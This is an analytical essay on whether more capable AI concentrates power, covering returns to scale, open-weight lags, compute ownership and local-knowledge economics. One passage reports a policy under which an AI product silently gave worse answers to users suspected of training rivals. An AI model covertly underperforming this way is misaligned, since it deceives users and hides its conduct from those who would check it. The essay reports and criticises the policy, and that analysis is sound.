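# Does more capable AI necessarily concentrate power? The arguments, the history of trust at a distance, and the tools that might disperse power

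## What it means for power to be concentrated or dispersed

Power is concentrated when few actors can decide for many, and few others can check or replace them. People argued about whether computers concentrate power long before they argued about artificial intelligence (AI). Many now argue that more capable AI must concentrate power because it favours whoever has the most computers and data, lets governments run from the centre what they once had to leave to others, and frees rulers from needing other people's work. Others expect AI to give individuals and small groups abilities that only large organisations used to have, and perhaps to help strangers make agreements without an authority above them.

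Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, gave the first view a much-quoted slogan: "Crypto is libertarian and AI is communist." He said it at Stanford University's Hoover Institution on 31 January 2018, in a conversation with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, according to Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics* (2018). "Crypto" here means cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin, digital money that works without a central bank.

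Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Is Turning Left vs. Right Into Big Data vs. Privacy* has the longest quotations from the exchange. Thiel first said that crypto decentralises and AI centralises, then used political labels to put the same point more ideologically. He reasoned that AI depends on large stores of data, and that a government that controls the data can know more about its citizens than they know about themselves, and can then try to hold society together by central control instead of spontaneous order. His evidence was that the Chinese Communist Party loves AI and hates crypto. That is decent evidence that a government which already wants central control finds AI useful, but much weaker evidence that AI produces such governments where none existed.

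Thiel was the first to raise an obvious objection, that technologies do not map precisely onto political divisions. As crypto.news' *Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman* reports, he said this when Ferguson asked whether new divisions, such as authoritarian against democratic, would replace left and right, and he called prediction a "treacherous business". He made an exception for the contrast between centralisation and decentralisation, where the fit seemed tight. Hoffman kept the pairing but changed the labels, calling crypto "anarchy" and AI "the rule of law", in wording that Quartz's *Almost half of cryptocurrency and bitcoin bros identify as libertarian* also gives. Hoffman's objection is more serious than it sounds, because an authority that can see what people do and punish them for it can oppress them, but it can also hold cheats to account.

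Thiel has since changed how he uses the word "communist". *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of his later views on an effective altruism forum, describes his fear of a stagnant global state that promises peace and safety, and his view that AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) reports that at the Aspen Ideas Festival in the summer of 2026 he said the Pope, who had urged governments to regulate AI, was unwittingly acting as a "Chinese communist agent". This need not contradict his 2018 remark, which was about who controls people's data, while the 2026 remark was about who may restrain the companies that build AI. A person can want control of data to be spread widely and still fear a central body with power over AI companies, so a claim about centralisation means little unless its author says which decisions it covers.

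### Power, inequality and concentration

"Power" has two senses that are easily confused. *Power to* is the ability to bring about a result, such as translating a letter or finding a tumour in a scan. *Power over* is the ability to make others do things, or to decide matters for them, whether or not they agree. Both can grow at once. *Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman talk political progressiveness, inequality in Silicon Valley* (The Stanford Daily, 2018) reports that Hoffman, at the Stanford event, praised Airbnb and eBay as companies whose users become "micro-entrepreneurs". Someone who lets a room through Airbnb gains power to earn a living, but the company also gains power over that person, since it sets the fees, orders the search results and can remove the listing. Hoffman's point holds for power to, but it doesn't settle whether power is becoming concentrated, which depends on power over.

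Concentration of power also differs from inequality, which is a difference in what people have. Concentration depends on who decides and who can stop them. Suppose a company has 100 voting shares, of which one person owns 51 and forty-nine other people own one each. If a simple majority settles everything, the large shareholder decides alone, even though the others own almost half the company. If the company's rules instead require 67 votes, the large shareholder needs the support of sixteen others to pass anything, though the others still cannot pass anything without the large shareholder. Ownership is as unequal as before, but power is less concentrated. Power can also be concentrated where incomes are equal, as in a commune where everyone draws the same income but one leader decides where each member lives and works.

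Power can therefore be more or less concentrated, and counting the decision-makers does not measure how much. A prime minister decides a great deal for millions of people, but voters, courts and the prime minister's own party can all force him or her out of office. A ruler with the same formal duties whom nobody can remove holds far more concentrated power.

### Four things that people call decentralised

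Strictly, decentralisation means spreading decision rights among many actors. In practice people use the word for at least four things: who owns a system, who makes the decisions about it, where its machines are, and who uses it. Often one of these is dispersed while another is concentrated. Millions of savers may own a company through their pension funds but never choose a director, and a firm may run data centres on five continents from one head office. Cryptocurrency can come closer to the strict sense, because dissenters need nobody's permission to leave and take the system with them. Crypto.news notes that people who dislike a currency's direction can copy its software and start another, which is how Bitcoin Cash split from Bitcoin.

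Three awkward cases show how much depends on keeping the four apart.

| Case | Ownership | Decisions | Machines or other means | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot with a billion users and one owner | One company | One company | Many data centres, one operator | A billion people |
| A federation whose members all obey one dominant member | Each member owns its own assets | Equal on paper, one member's in practice | Spread, with the decisive ones in one member's hands | All members |
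| A free AI model that only a few can afford to run | Anyone may hold a copy | Each operator decides for its own copy | A few rich operators | The operators and whoever they serve |

The chatbot is decentralised in its use and in the location of its machines, but one company owns it and makes every decision about it. How much power this gives the company depends on whether users can leave, and whether a court, a regulator or anyone else can overrule it. If five rivals offer much the same service and a user can switch in an afternoon, the company decides the terms of a product and little more. If hospitals and ministries have rebuilt their work around the chatbot, and most users get their news from it, the company can change what a billion people read, or cut off an office that cannot function without the service. The number of users is the same in both cases, so it does not measure the company's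 power.

A federation can formally disperse power while one member holds most of it. Imagine ten states with one vote each, where one state supplies the army and has lent money to the other nine. Every vote goes its way. Someone who read only the constitution would conclude that power is dispersed, and the voting record alone wouldn't show them whether the other states agree with the dominant one or obey it. To tell the difference, they could look at what happened to the last state that voted against it. The same test applies to any technical network that is formally open to all but in which most members depend on one company for software or money.

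The hardest case is the free, open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download and run. If running it takes a building full of expensive chips, most people gain little from being allowed to do so, and power over the model's use is concentrated today, as it is with the chatbot. But nobody can withdraw the model. A university, or a group of towns pooling their money, could run it themselves, and if computing gets cheaper, more people could do so without asking permission. The chatbot's owner could refuse to give people that option. Use and control can therefore spread separately, and either can spread much further than the other.

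### How strong is the claim?

People who say that AI concentrates power may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence. The *inevitability claim* is that AI concentrates power no matter what people do. The *default claim* is that it does so unless people act to prevent it. The *conditional claim* is that it does so under some conditions but not others.

Thiel does not hold the inevitability claim. In a 2019 talk, transcribed in Mind Matters' *COSM Speaker Peter Thiel* (2021), he repeated that AI is communist "because it's centralized" but insisted that the future of technology is a matter of human agency and "not deterministic". According to Thiel, people in 1969 expected a few large computers to run everything. By 1999 they expected the internet to break up large organisations, and by 2019 they again expected centralisation, this time under Google and governments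 like it. Two reversals in fifty years are a good reason to distrust anyone who predicts politics from technology, but they do not refute the inevitability claim, since a trend can exist while forecasters misjudge it.

To support the inevitability claim, someone would have to find a mechanism that concentrates power under any law and at any price of computing, and show that power becomes concentrated even in countries with very different policies. A single society that used highly capable AI for a long time and kept power dispersed would count heavily against the claim. That society would also have to survive, because the most serious argument for inevitability is that a society that disperses power may lose to a rival that does not. Thiel came close to making this argument in the same talk, when he defended the large American technology companies by saying that the most likely alternative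 was even more centralisation, in the form of Chinese companies under Communist Party control. Thiel offered no evidence that more centralised rivals generally win, but if they do, the choices of any one country hardly matter.

Chris Dixon, who is involved with blockchains (shared records that many parties keep without a central record keeper), makes the default claim in Conversations with Tyler's *Chris Dixon on Blockchains, AI, and the Future of the Internet*. Dixon says that AI, "left unchecked on its current trajectory", will probably bring further consolidation and reward companies with a lot of data and capital, and sees blockchains as a counterweight. The default claim is more likely to be right if power concentrates where nobody intervenes and stays dispersed where somebody does. It is less likely to be right if falling prices and new competitors spread power without deliberate effort.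 It is also wrong if every effort to prevent concentration fails, because then the inevitability claim is right.

Supporters of the default claim tend to pass over a difficulty. Governments already grant patents, subsidise chip factories and police mergers, so we can't look to any country to see what happens when people do nothing. Anyone making the claim carefully has to state a starting point, such as current law and spending trends.

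The conditional claim, that AI concentrates power under some conditions, is the easiest to defend. Stated that loosely, it is also the least informative, because it is very hard to disprove. It becomes worth testing when the conditions are specified. For example, the claim might be that power concentrates when only a handful of organisations can afford to train a leading model, and disperses when many can. If hundreds of organisations became able to afford training but the same three still made the decisions, that condition would be wrong, or at least insufficient.

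### Why agreements matter to the question

One candidate condition has little to do with computers. It is whether people can rely on each other without a common superior.

Suppose a kitchen is worth 10,000 euros to a homeowner and costs a builder 6,000 to make, and they agree on a price of 8,000. Each stands to gain 2,000. But if the owner pays first, the builder can disappear with 8,000 instead of earning 2,000. If the builder works first, the owner can keep the kitchen and refuse to pay. Both can see this, so neither will go first, and the deal fails. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal good for both sides fails because one side would gain by breaking it later and both know this.

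*Enforcement* is whatever makes breaking an agreement worse for someone than keeping it. When the owner pays first, the builder gains 6,000 by cheating, so the builder must expect to lose more than that. A court that catches only half of all cheats must therefore set a penalty above 12,000. Lost business can also deter the builder, without a court. If word gets round and the builder loses four later jobs, each worth 2,000 in profit, the 8,000 loss is enough. The owner can also split the price into five payments, each made before a fifth of the work. The builder then saves only 1,200 by walking away at the last stage, so a much smaller penalty can deter cheating.

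Gossip helps neighbours keep their agreements, and working in small steps helps when a job can be divided. Neither helps much between strangers who will deal once, over a long distance, for a large sum. Such strangers tend to turn to a superior whom both must obey, and in the seventeenth century Thomas Hobbes based much of his case for an all-powerful sovereign on this need. The same need makes Hoffman's phrase "the rule of law" a strong reply to Thiel. If strangers can keep agreements only under a common superior, then a world with more dealings between strangers needs more such superiors, or larger ones, and where power is dispersed, people won't dare to make some bargains. More of those bargains become possible when strangers have other means of enforcement, as merchants trading across political borders sometimes did.

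A superior does not fully solve the problem, because a state that can take 12,000 euros from a dishonest builder can also take it from an honest one. The state might gain by breaking its promise to punish only cheats, so the builder and the owner can rely on that promise only if someone can check or replace the people who run the state.

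## Returns to scale, and how quickly AI capability spreads

The main economic argument that AI concentrates power starts from what it costs to build. It has four premises:

1. Computing power, data and money make AI systems more capable.
2. Returns to scale are increasing, so an organisation with twice the resources makes more than twice the progress.
3. Others cannot copy the leader's advances fast enough to make up the difference.
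4. A lead in AI gives whoever holds it power over others.

If all of these premises are true, the leader pulls further ahead every year and ends up deciding for everyone else. The argument fails if any one of them is false. If others can copy quickly, the leader pays for advances that its rivals soon have too. And if a lead in AI brings no power over other people, the best AI company can stay ahead without deciding for everyone else, much as the best piano maker can.

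Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, applies the argument to governments and companies of all kinds in his essay *Balance of power* (2025). If an organisation with twice the resources makes more than twice the progress, it will have slightly more than twice as much next year, and the largest will eventually control everything. Buterin thinks two forces prevented this for most of history. Large organisations suffer from internal conflicts and slow communication, and their knowledge spreads as people change jobs and competitors take products apart. He worries that technology has weakened both forces. Automation lets a few people do what once took thousands, and a company can now sell software or a locked device that customers can use but cannot inspect or change.

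Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, applies the argument to AI in *All Watched Over* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory. More intelligence takes more computing, data and electricity, so AI systems keep getting bigger, and the few who can afford them may capture all the value they produce. Barak also expects economic and military competition to tempt people into handing control to the AI systems themselves. He worries that concentration could be the "default path" but says it is not inevitable, because people and legislators can give up some efficiency to preserve freedom.

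### How a lead compounds

Suppose a leader has 100 units of computing power and a follower has 50. If both grow at 10% a year, compounded continuously, they have 272 and 136 after ten years. The gap has grown from 50 units to 136, but the leader still has twice as much, because growth in proportion to size leaves the ratio unchanged.

Now let the growth rate itself rise with size. Each grows at a yearly rate of 0.1 × √(size/100), so the leader starts at 10% and the follower at about 7%. The solution is

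size after *t* years = 100 / (*a* − 0.05*t*)²

where *a* is 1 for the leader and 1.414 (the square root of 2) for the follower. After ten years the leader has 100/0.5², which is 400, and the follower has 100/0.914², or about 120. The ratio has gone from 2 to 3.3, and five years later it is 7.

In the same formula, the leader's size becomes infinite at year 20, when the denominator reaches zero. Real organisations run out of chips, electricity or customers long before that. Increasing returns can therefore hold only for a while, and how far ahead the leader gets depends on how long they last. The formula alone can't support a prediction of permanent dominance.

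Copying makes a large difference. Suppose the follower also closes a fixed share of its gap with the leader at the end of each year.

| Assumption | Leader after 10 years | Follower after 10 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both grow at 10% a year | 272 | 136 | 2.0 |
| Growth rate rises with size, no copying | 400 | 120 | 3.3 |
| Growth rate rises with size, follower copies 2% of the gap each year | 400 | 162 | 2.5 |
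| Growth rate rises with size, follower copies 10% of the gap each year | 400 | 287 | 1.4 |

A follower who copies a tenth of the gap each year catches up considerably at first, even though returns to scale favour the leader throughout. But the leader's growth rate keeps climbing while the copying rate stays the same, so the ratio of leader to follower starts to rise again from about year 13. If progress accelerates, followers have to copy faster to avoid falling further behind.

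### Do bigger developers make faster progress?

Barak's point about resources rests on scaling laws, which are curves that researchers fit to many training runs to relate a model's errors to the computing power and data used to train it. On these curves, each tenfold increase in computing cuts the error by roughly the same percentage. If the first tenfold increase cuts it by a tenth, the next does about the same but takes ten times as much added computing. Measured this way, returns diminish, so any increasing returns have to come from somewhere else.

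One source of returns to scale is the fixed cost of training. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, puts the full cost of training a new version of a leading model in the billions of dollars. He wants a publicly supported research effort to compete with the big developers. A model that costs $2 billion to train costs $200 per user if ten million people use it, but only $2 per user if a billion do. Another source is the data that users supply. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says closed developers, who keep their models on their own servers, could pull ahead of open ones by training directly on users' feedback.

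A leader can also use its best models to build the next ones. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Data Insights* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026. Greater use doesn't show how much faster the research goes, but if the models speed it up a lot, that feedback is the best reason to expect the accelerating curve in the worked example.

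Revenue has followed such a curve so far. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue grew from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion in August 2026, and that the yearly growth factor rose from 3.1 to 4.7 and then to 7.5. But a new industry's growth can speed up for reasons unrelated to the size of its firms, for instance because the product has become good enough for office work. Comparing the two firms is a better test, and the smaller one grew faster. Anthropic had far less revenue than OpenAI in 2024 and had nearly caught up by 2026. Its spending on computing has also been growing faster, about fourfold a year against OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year, outpacing OpenAI's 3x*.

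Having the most computing power does not guarantee the best model. In October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 highest of the leading models, at 58 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). OpenAI and Google had probably both used more computing than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but their best models scored 53. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the much smaller Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55. There is good evidence that a developer needs a great deal of computing to compete at all, but little evidence that the developer with the most moves steadily ahead of its competitors.

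### How far behind are the followers?

Open-weight models are a good test of whether others can copy a lead, because once one matches a closed model, the closed model's owner is no longer the only one with that level of ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open models' scores on a broad index of tests with the dates when a publicly available closed model first reached those scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

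Other measures give longer lags. On its own broad index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, roughly the difference in ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, found that the best open model was six to seven months behind in October at finding and exploiting security flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a lag of four to seven months in the same field that summer, down from six to ten months for earlier models.

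The measured lag of open models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or because the questions turn up in its training data, so the private figure is probably more accurate. Researchers also disagree about the trend. That comparison found the smallest gap around January 2025, while yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that the gap peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and shrank to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026.

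All these figures leave out models the public cannot use, so the published lags are minimums. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company trains a model in March and uses it only for its own research until releasing it in August, its lead is five months longer than any public comparison shows.

How the followers catch up also matters. One method is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, and the owner of the better model can try to block it. American developers tightened their defences in the summer of 2026, and Chinese companies then released no flagship model for about two months, which many took as proof that they had relied on distillation. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) treats the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro that October as a counterexample, and reports Moonshot's statement that its previous model,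 K3, owed its gains to new design and not to copying. The release is weaker evidence than it seems, because K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, as *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes, and may still have benefited from whatever Moonshot learned before the defences were tightened. If distillation accounts for much of the catching up, leaders can lengthen the lag by guarding their models more closely.

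### What a short lag is worth

A follower that stays three months behind the leader can still fall further behind in ability. In the worked example without copying, the follower reaches every level 8.3 years after the leader. Yet the leader has twice the follower's ability at the start and seven times as much after 15 years, because growth speeds up and the same 8.3 years makes a larger difference.

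The same arithmetic converts a lag in months into a share of the leader's computing. The computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. At that rate, a developer three months behind has about 70% of the leader's computing, and one six and a half months behind has about 45%. If growth sped up to a hundredfold a year, a developer three months behind would have only 32%, so a steady lag is little reassurance to anyone who expects AI to speed up AI research.

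A short lead can also be worth a lot of money. Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up on tasks that are no longer the most valuable. China's six leading AI companies, several of which publish their models' weights, earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Part of the gap comes from lower prices (Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5) and a different home market, but OpenAI and Anthropic can still spend the extra money on staying ahead.

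Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic at first gave it only to defenders it trusted, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3, an open model with similar strengths, arrived about five months later (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic used its lead for defence, but it alone decided who got the head start. A lead of a few months gives lasting power only if its holder can do something with it that others cannot undo once they catch up, such as disabling a rival's weapons or signing up customers who later find it too hard to leave.

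### Who owns the computers

AI models spread much faster than the data centers that produce them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. By the same estimate, Google alone had about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

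Most of the companies that own the chips do not make the leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together they used about 6 million of the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents then in operation. The rest, more than half of the world's AI computing, was used for other purposes, such as choosing advertisements or running smaller companies' models.

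That could change within a few years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a case where OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. After five years they have about 80%. If the world total instead grows 3.3-fold a year, as Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, they end up with about 52%. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the two companies to control most usable computing as early as 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He reasons that new chips do three to five times as much work per watt, so whoever gets half of the new ones will soon have more computing power than all the old ones provide.

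A slump in AI investment might not reverse this. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US communications regulator, warns that if investment collapsed, as railway investment once did, the dominant firms could buy their failing rivals. He calls on regulators to act first.

Renting computing also divides power between AI developers and the companies they rent from, since a developer can have the best model and still depend on a competitor to run it. Anthropic gets most of its computing from Amazon and Google, and Google competes with it. In 2026 Anthropic also rented an entire data centre from xAI, another rival.

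Governments can restrict both, because so few companies make the most advanced chips that a state with authority over them can cut off a whole country. The United States has used this power against China. After it tightened controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, official Nvidia exports to China paused and Huawei became the country's main source of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. By one estimate, smugglers brought in over 100,000 advanced chips in 2024, but China would need millions to come close to the big American companies. Insofar as export rules keep Chinese developers behind, the concentration of computing power results from a government policy that could be changed.

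The rules have not stopped Chinese developers from staying within months of the lead. With about 5% of the world's computing, Chinese companies made the open model that is now three months behind. Their real share is larger, because the 5% leaves out smuggled chips and computers they rent abroad. Even if it were twice as large, either computing would matter less than the argument assumes or copying would work very well. The premise that others cannot copy fast enough therefore looks false today for the published state of the art. It is more plausible for the ability to produce the next advance, which takes money and chips that few can get. Developers may eventually get around this limit by pooling computers that belong to many owners, but none of today's leading models was made that way.

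### Using a technology and controlling it

AI can spread quickly without giving the people who use it control over it. *Diffusion of use* means that more people can use a technology on terms set by its owner, as with a chatbot that has a billion users and one owner. *Diffusion of control* means that more people can inspect, change, copy and run the technology without the owner's permission.

Konwinski gives an example of how an owner can use the control it keeps over its model. In 2026 Anthropic had a policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that the decision was its to make. Critics were able to restrain Anthropic, but only because they found out about the policy. Users of a closed model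 cannot examine it to see whether it gives them worse answers than it gives others.

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows why it matters who can run a model. Three days after the launch, Moonshot ran so short of computing that it stopped taking new subscribers, and everyone else had to wait because no other company could run the model yet. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that Moonshot had already promised to publish the weights within days, after which other companies could host and modify the model. It also quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who fears that a world dominated by open-weight models would be "full AI communism", whereas Thiel used the same word for the opposite arrangement, in which control of AI is centralized.

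Downloading a model's weights gives users real but incomplete control. They usually do not get the training data, and they have no right to next year's model, which Moonshot may decide not to release. If the best models keep improving as fast as they have recently, a copy that nobody can take away may be of little use in competition after two years.

### Mainframes and personal computers

People who expect AI to disperse power often point to the history of computing. In the 1960s, computers were huge, expensive machines made by companies such as IBM, and many on the left saw them as tools of the military. Barak recalls the Californian hobbyists who believed small, cheap machines could free people instead, and whose work led to the Apple II and the personal computer. He sees today's AI systems as the new mainframes, except that they are getting larger.

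The comparison with mainframes holds better for any fixed level of ability than for the best models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models of a year or less before (*Open-weight models*). So abilities that once needed a data centre do move onto people's desks, much as mainframe computing did. But the best open models have become harder to run on a personal computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, which even at half a byte each take up 1,500 gigabytes of memory, almost fifty times the 32 gigabytes in a good laptop.

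The disadvantage of having a weaker model depends on the task. A bank's bigger computer did not make an Apple II any less useful for household accounts. Likewise, an AI model that drafts letters or explains a diagnosis is useful whatever models other people have. But people compete with each other when they trade shares, fight a lawsuit or defend a network, and someone with a year-old model may lose to someone with a new one. Cheap AI therefore increases what people can do much more reliably than it protects them from others' power over them.

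The personal computer dispersed less power than its inventors hoped. Hundreds of millions of people came to own one, but most of the machines ran Microsoft's operating system. Konwinski argues that telephone and computer companies had every incentive to close the internet, and that it stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed its protocols so that anyone could build on them without permission. If that is right, cheap hardware made it possible to disperse power, but people still had to choose to do it.

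### Making technology spread

Buterin wants governments and engineers to make such choices deliberately. One of his remedies is mandated diffusion, in which the law forces companies to share what they would rather keep. He cites the European Union's requirement that phones use a common charging socket, and bans on non-compete agreements, since employees who join a competitor take their know-how with them. He also suggests a tax that is higher the more proprietary a product is, and zero for a company that shares its technology.

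His other main remedy is adversarial interoperability, a term from the writer Cory Doctorow. It means making a product that works with another company's product without that company's permission, such as cheap ink for its printers or an alternative app for reading its social network. Users can then stop using part of the company's system without giving up the rest, so the company has less power to set their terms.

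One objection to mandated diffusion is that nobody will pay for advances that rivals get for free. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and earns $500 million a month until others have it, and nothing after that. If the law forces the company to publish it after three months, the company loses $500 million. If the law allows a year, it makes a $4 billion profit. The objection is strong against immediate sharing but much weaker against sharing after a delay. Current spending also suggests that the example is too pessimistic. Open models already follow within months, yet Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by You's figures. A company would be unlikely to spend that much if copying wiped out its profits.

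Enforcement is harder because officials can see whether a phone has the right socket, but they cannot easily tell whether a company has handed over its best model or its second-best, or how proprietary a product is for tax purposes. A developer could also keep its best model for internal use and sell nothing that falls under the rule. And a country that forces only its own companies to share may help foreign rivals that share nothing. To close these gaps, a government, perhaps jointly with others, would need the right to inspect every large developer, which is a great deal of power for one authority. Barak warns that we may not be able to reach a decentralised future if we rely on centralised means.

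Adversarial interoperability requires less of the state, which mainly has to stop punishing people who break digital locks. But it works best on products that customers physically possess. A rival can buy a printer and take it apart, while a closed AI model stays on its owner's servers and outsiders see only its answers. They can still write software that moves a user's records to another service, or train their own model on those answers, but the owner can respond by changing the interface or closing the account.

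## Local knowledge: would AI make central control more efficient?

A company or government with most of a country's computers can still make bad decisions for people far away, because it knows too little about their circumstances. Many economists regard this ignorance as the best practical reason to leave decisions to many separate people. AI could weaken that reason if it lets a central office collect what local people know and process far more of it than human staff could.

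### Why knowledge favours local decisions

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), by the economist Friedrich Hayek, is the classic statement of the argument. Hayek was answering colleagues who thought a planning board could direct a whole economy. If the board knew everyone's wants and every available resource and technique, finding the best plan would be a problem of pure logic. But nobody has all that information. Each person has a few pieces of it, often incomplete and in conflict with what others believe.

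Hayek granted that well-chosen experts might be the best keepers of scientific knowledge, but his argument concerned "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which flats are free this week. They cannot adequately report this to a central board as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may decide what should be done. Hayek also thought that economic problems arise only because of change, so a plan based on last month's reports fails when circumstances change, which is when people most need a new decision.

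People on the spot still need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that they learn it from prices. If tin becomes scarce, a manufacturer who sees the price rise will use less of it, without having to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Hayek was therefore comparing two ways of moving information, bringing local knowledge to the centre or giving local people the little they need to know about everyone else. He said the better system is the one that makes fuller use of existing knowledge, so a technology that makes it much easier to inform the centre could change which system is better.

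Even a fully informed centre would need time to process the information. Herbert Simon wrote in a 1971 essay, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He argued that most of the burden of information falls on whoever has to read it. If 100 shops each send head office a ten-page report every day, someone there has to read 1,000 pages a day. A new computer or department helps only if it takes in more information than it passes on. In his 1978 Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon added that computers have limited powers too. Decision makers therefore settle for a good enough answer, either by solving a simplified problem exactly or by solving a more realistic one roughly.

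### When should headquarters own the cafés?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens if AI removes both obstacles. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. The three first agree on who will own the cafés. Each manager then decides how much effort to put into learning the neighbourhood's tastes, and headquarters decides how much to invest in something such as the brand. No contract can specify these efforts in advance. When they later divide the profit, whoever owns a café can bargain for a larger share, because the others cannot use it without the owner, and so ownership affects how much effort each of them makes.

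They divide the profit by the Shapley value, under which each party receives its average contribution over every order in which the three could have joined the business. There are six orders. In three of them a given manager joins before headquarters and counts as working alone. In one the manager joins headquarters before the other manager does, and in two the manager joins last. The result then depends on two numbers:

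- λ, the coordination multiplier, is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. If coordination brings no gain, λ is 1.
- α, local autonomy, is the share of that effort's value that the manager could get from the café alone, without headquarters. It runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose an extra hour of learning local tastes adds 6 euros when a manager and headquarters run that one café together. If headquarters owns both cafés, the hour is worth 6λ to that pair, and the manager gets a sixth of it, or λ euros. A manager without a café can earn nothing alone. If the managers own their cafés, each gets a sixth of 6 euros from working with headquarters and half of 6α euros from the ability to work alone, which makes 1 + 3α. The manager's share of what all three can do together is the same either way. So managers try harder under central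 ownership if

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always invests more when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total when this condition holds. If α is 0.2, coordination has to multiply the value of the manager's effort by more than 1.6. If α is 0.5, meaning the manager could get half the value alone, the threshold rises to 2.5.

In Hayek's case, nobody can transfer a manager's knowledge, and a café is useless without it. If headquarters owns both cafés but has only one manager on its side, it cannot use the other café, so headquarters and that manager gain nothing from coordination. The manager now gets 1 euro under central ownership, but still gets 1 + 3α under local ownership. Headquarters has the same reason to invest under either arrangement. Local ownership is therefore better however large λ is, provided the managers can achieve anything alone.

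If AI lets headquarters copy what the managers know, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI can do this by digitising records and by learning from recordings of skilled people at work. It can also find patterns in sales data that no manager had noticed. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs point out in *Transformative AI and Firms* that a model can acquire tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and cannot easily write down. They add that anyone with the model's weights can copy this knowledge to another machine without explaining it. But a company can copy such knowledge to its local managers as easily as to headquarters, and managers may refuse to give it up or use tools that keep their data under their own control.

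### How much can the centre handle?

Simon's problem enters when there are many cafés. Let headquarters have *N* cafés but enough capacity to handle only *K* of them. If the managers are all alike, central ownership produces more when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

The table gives the threshold for ten cafés.

| Cafés headquarters can handle | λ must exceed, if α = 0.2 | λ must exceed, if α = 0.6 |
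|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 6.2 | 8.7 |
| 5 of 10 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.24 | 1.73 |

With α at 0.2, a headquarters that can handle only two cafés needs an implausibly large gain from coordination, while one that can handle all ten needs a gain of about a quarter. AI raises *K* because a model can now take in hundreds or thousands of pages at once and look up more as needed. But if AI also makes managers better able to work alone, α rises and so does the threshold, as in the second column.

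Both inequalities are sufficient but not necessary conditions. In the model, central ownership is better whenever λ is above the threshold, but it may also be better below it, for example if headquarters' investment in the brand matters more than anything the managers do. So a λ of 1.2, which is below the threshold of 1.24, does not show that local ownership is better.

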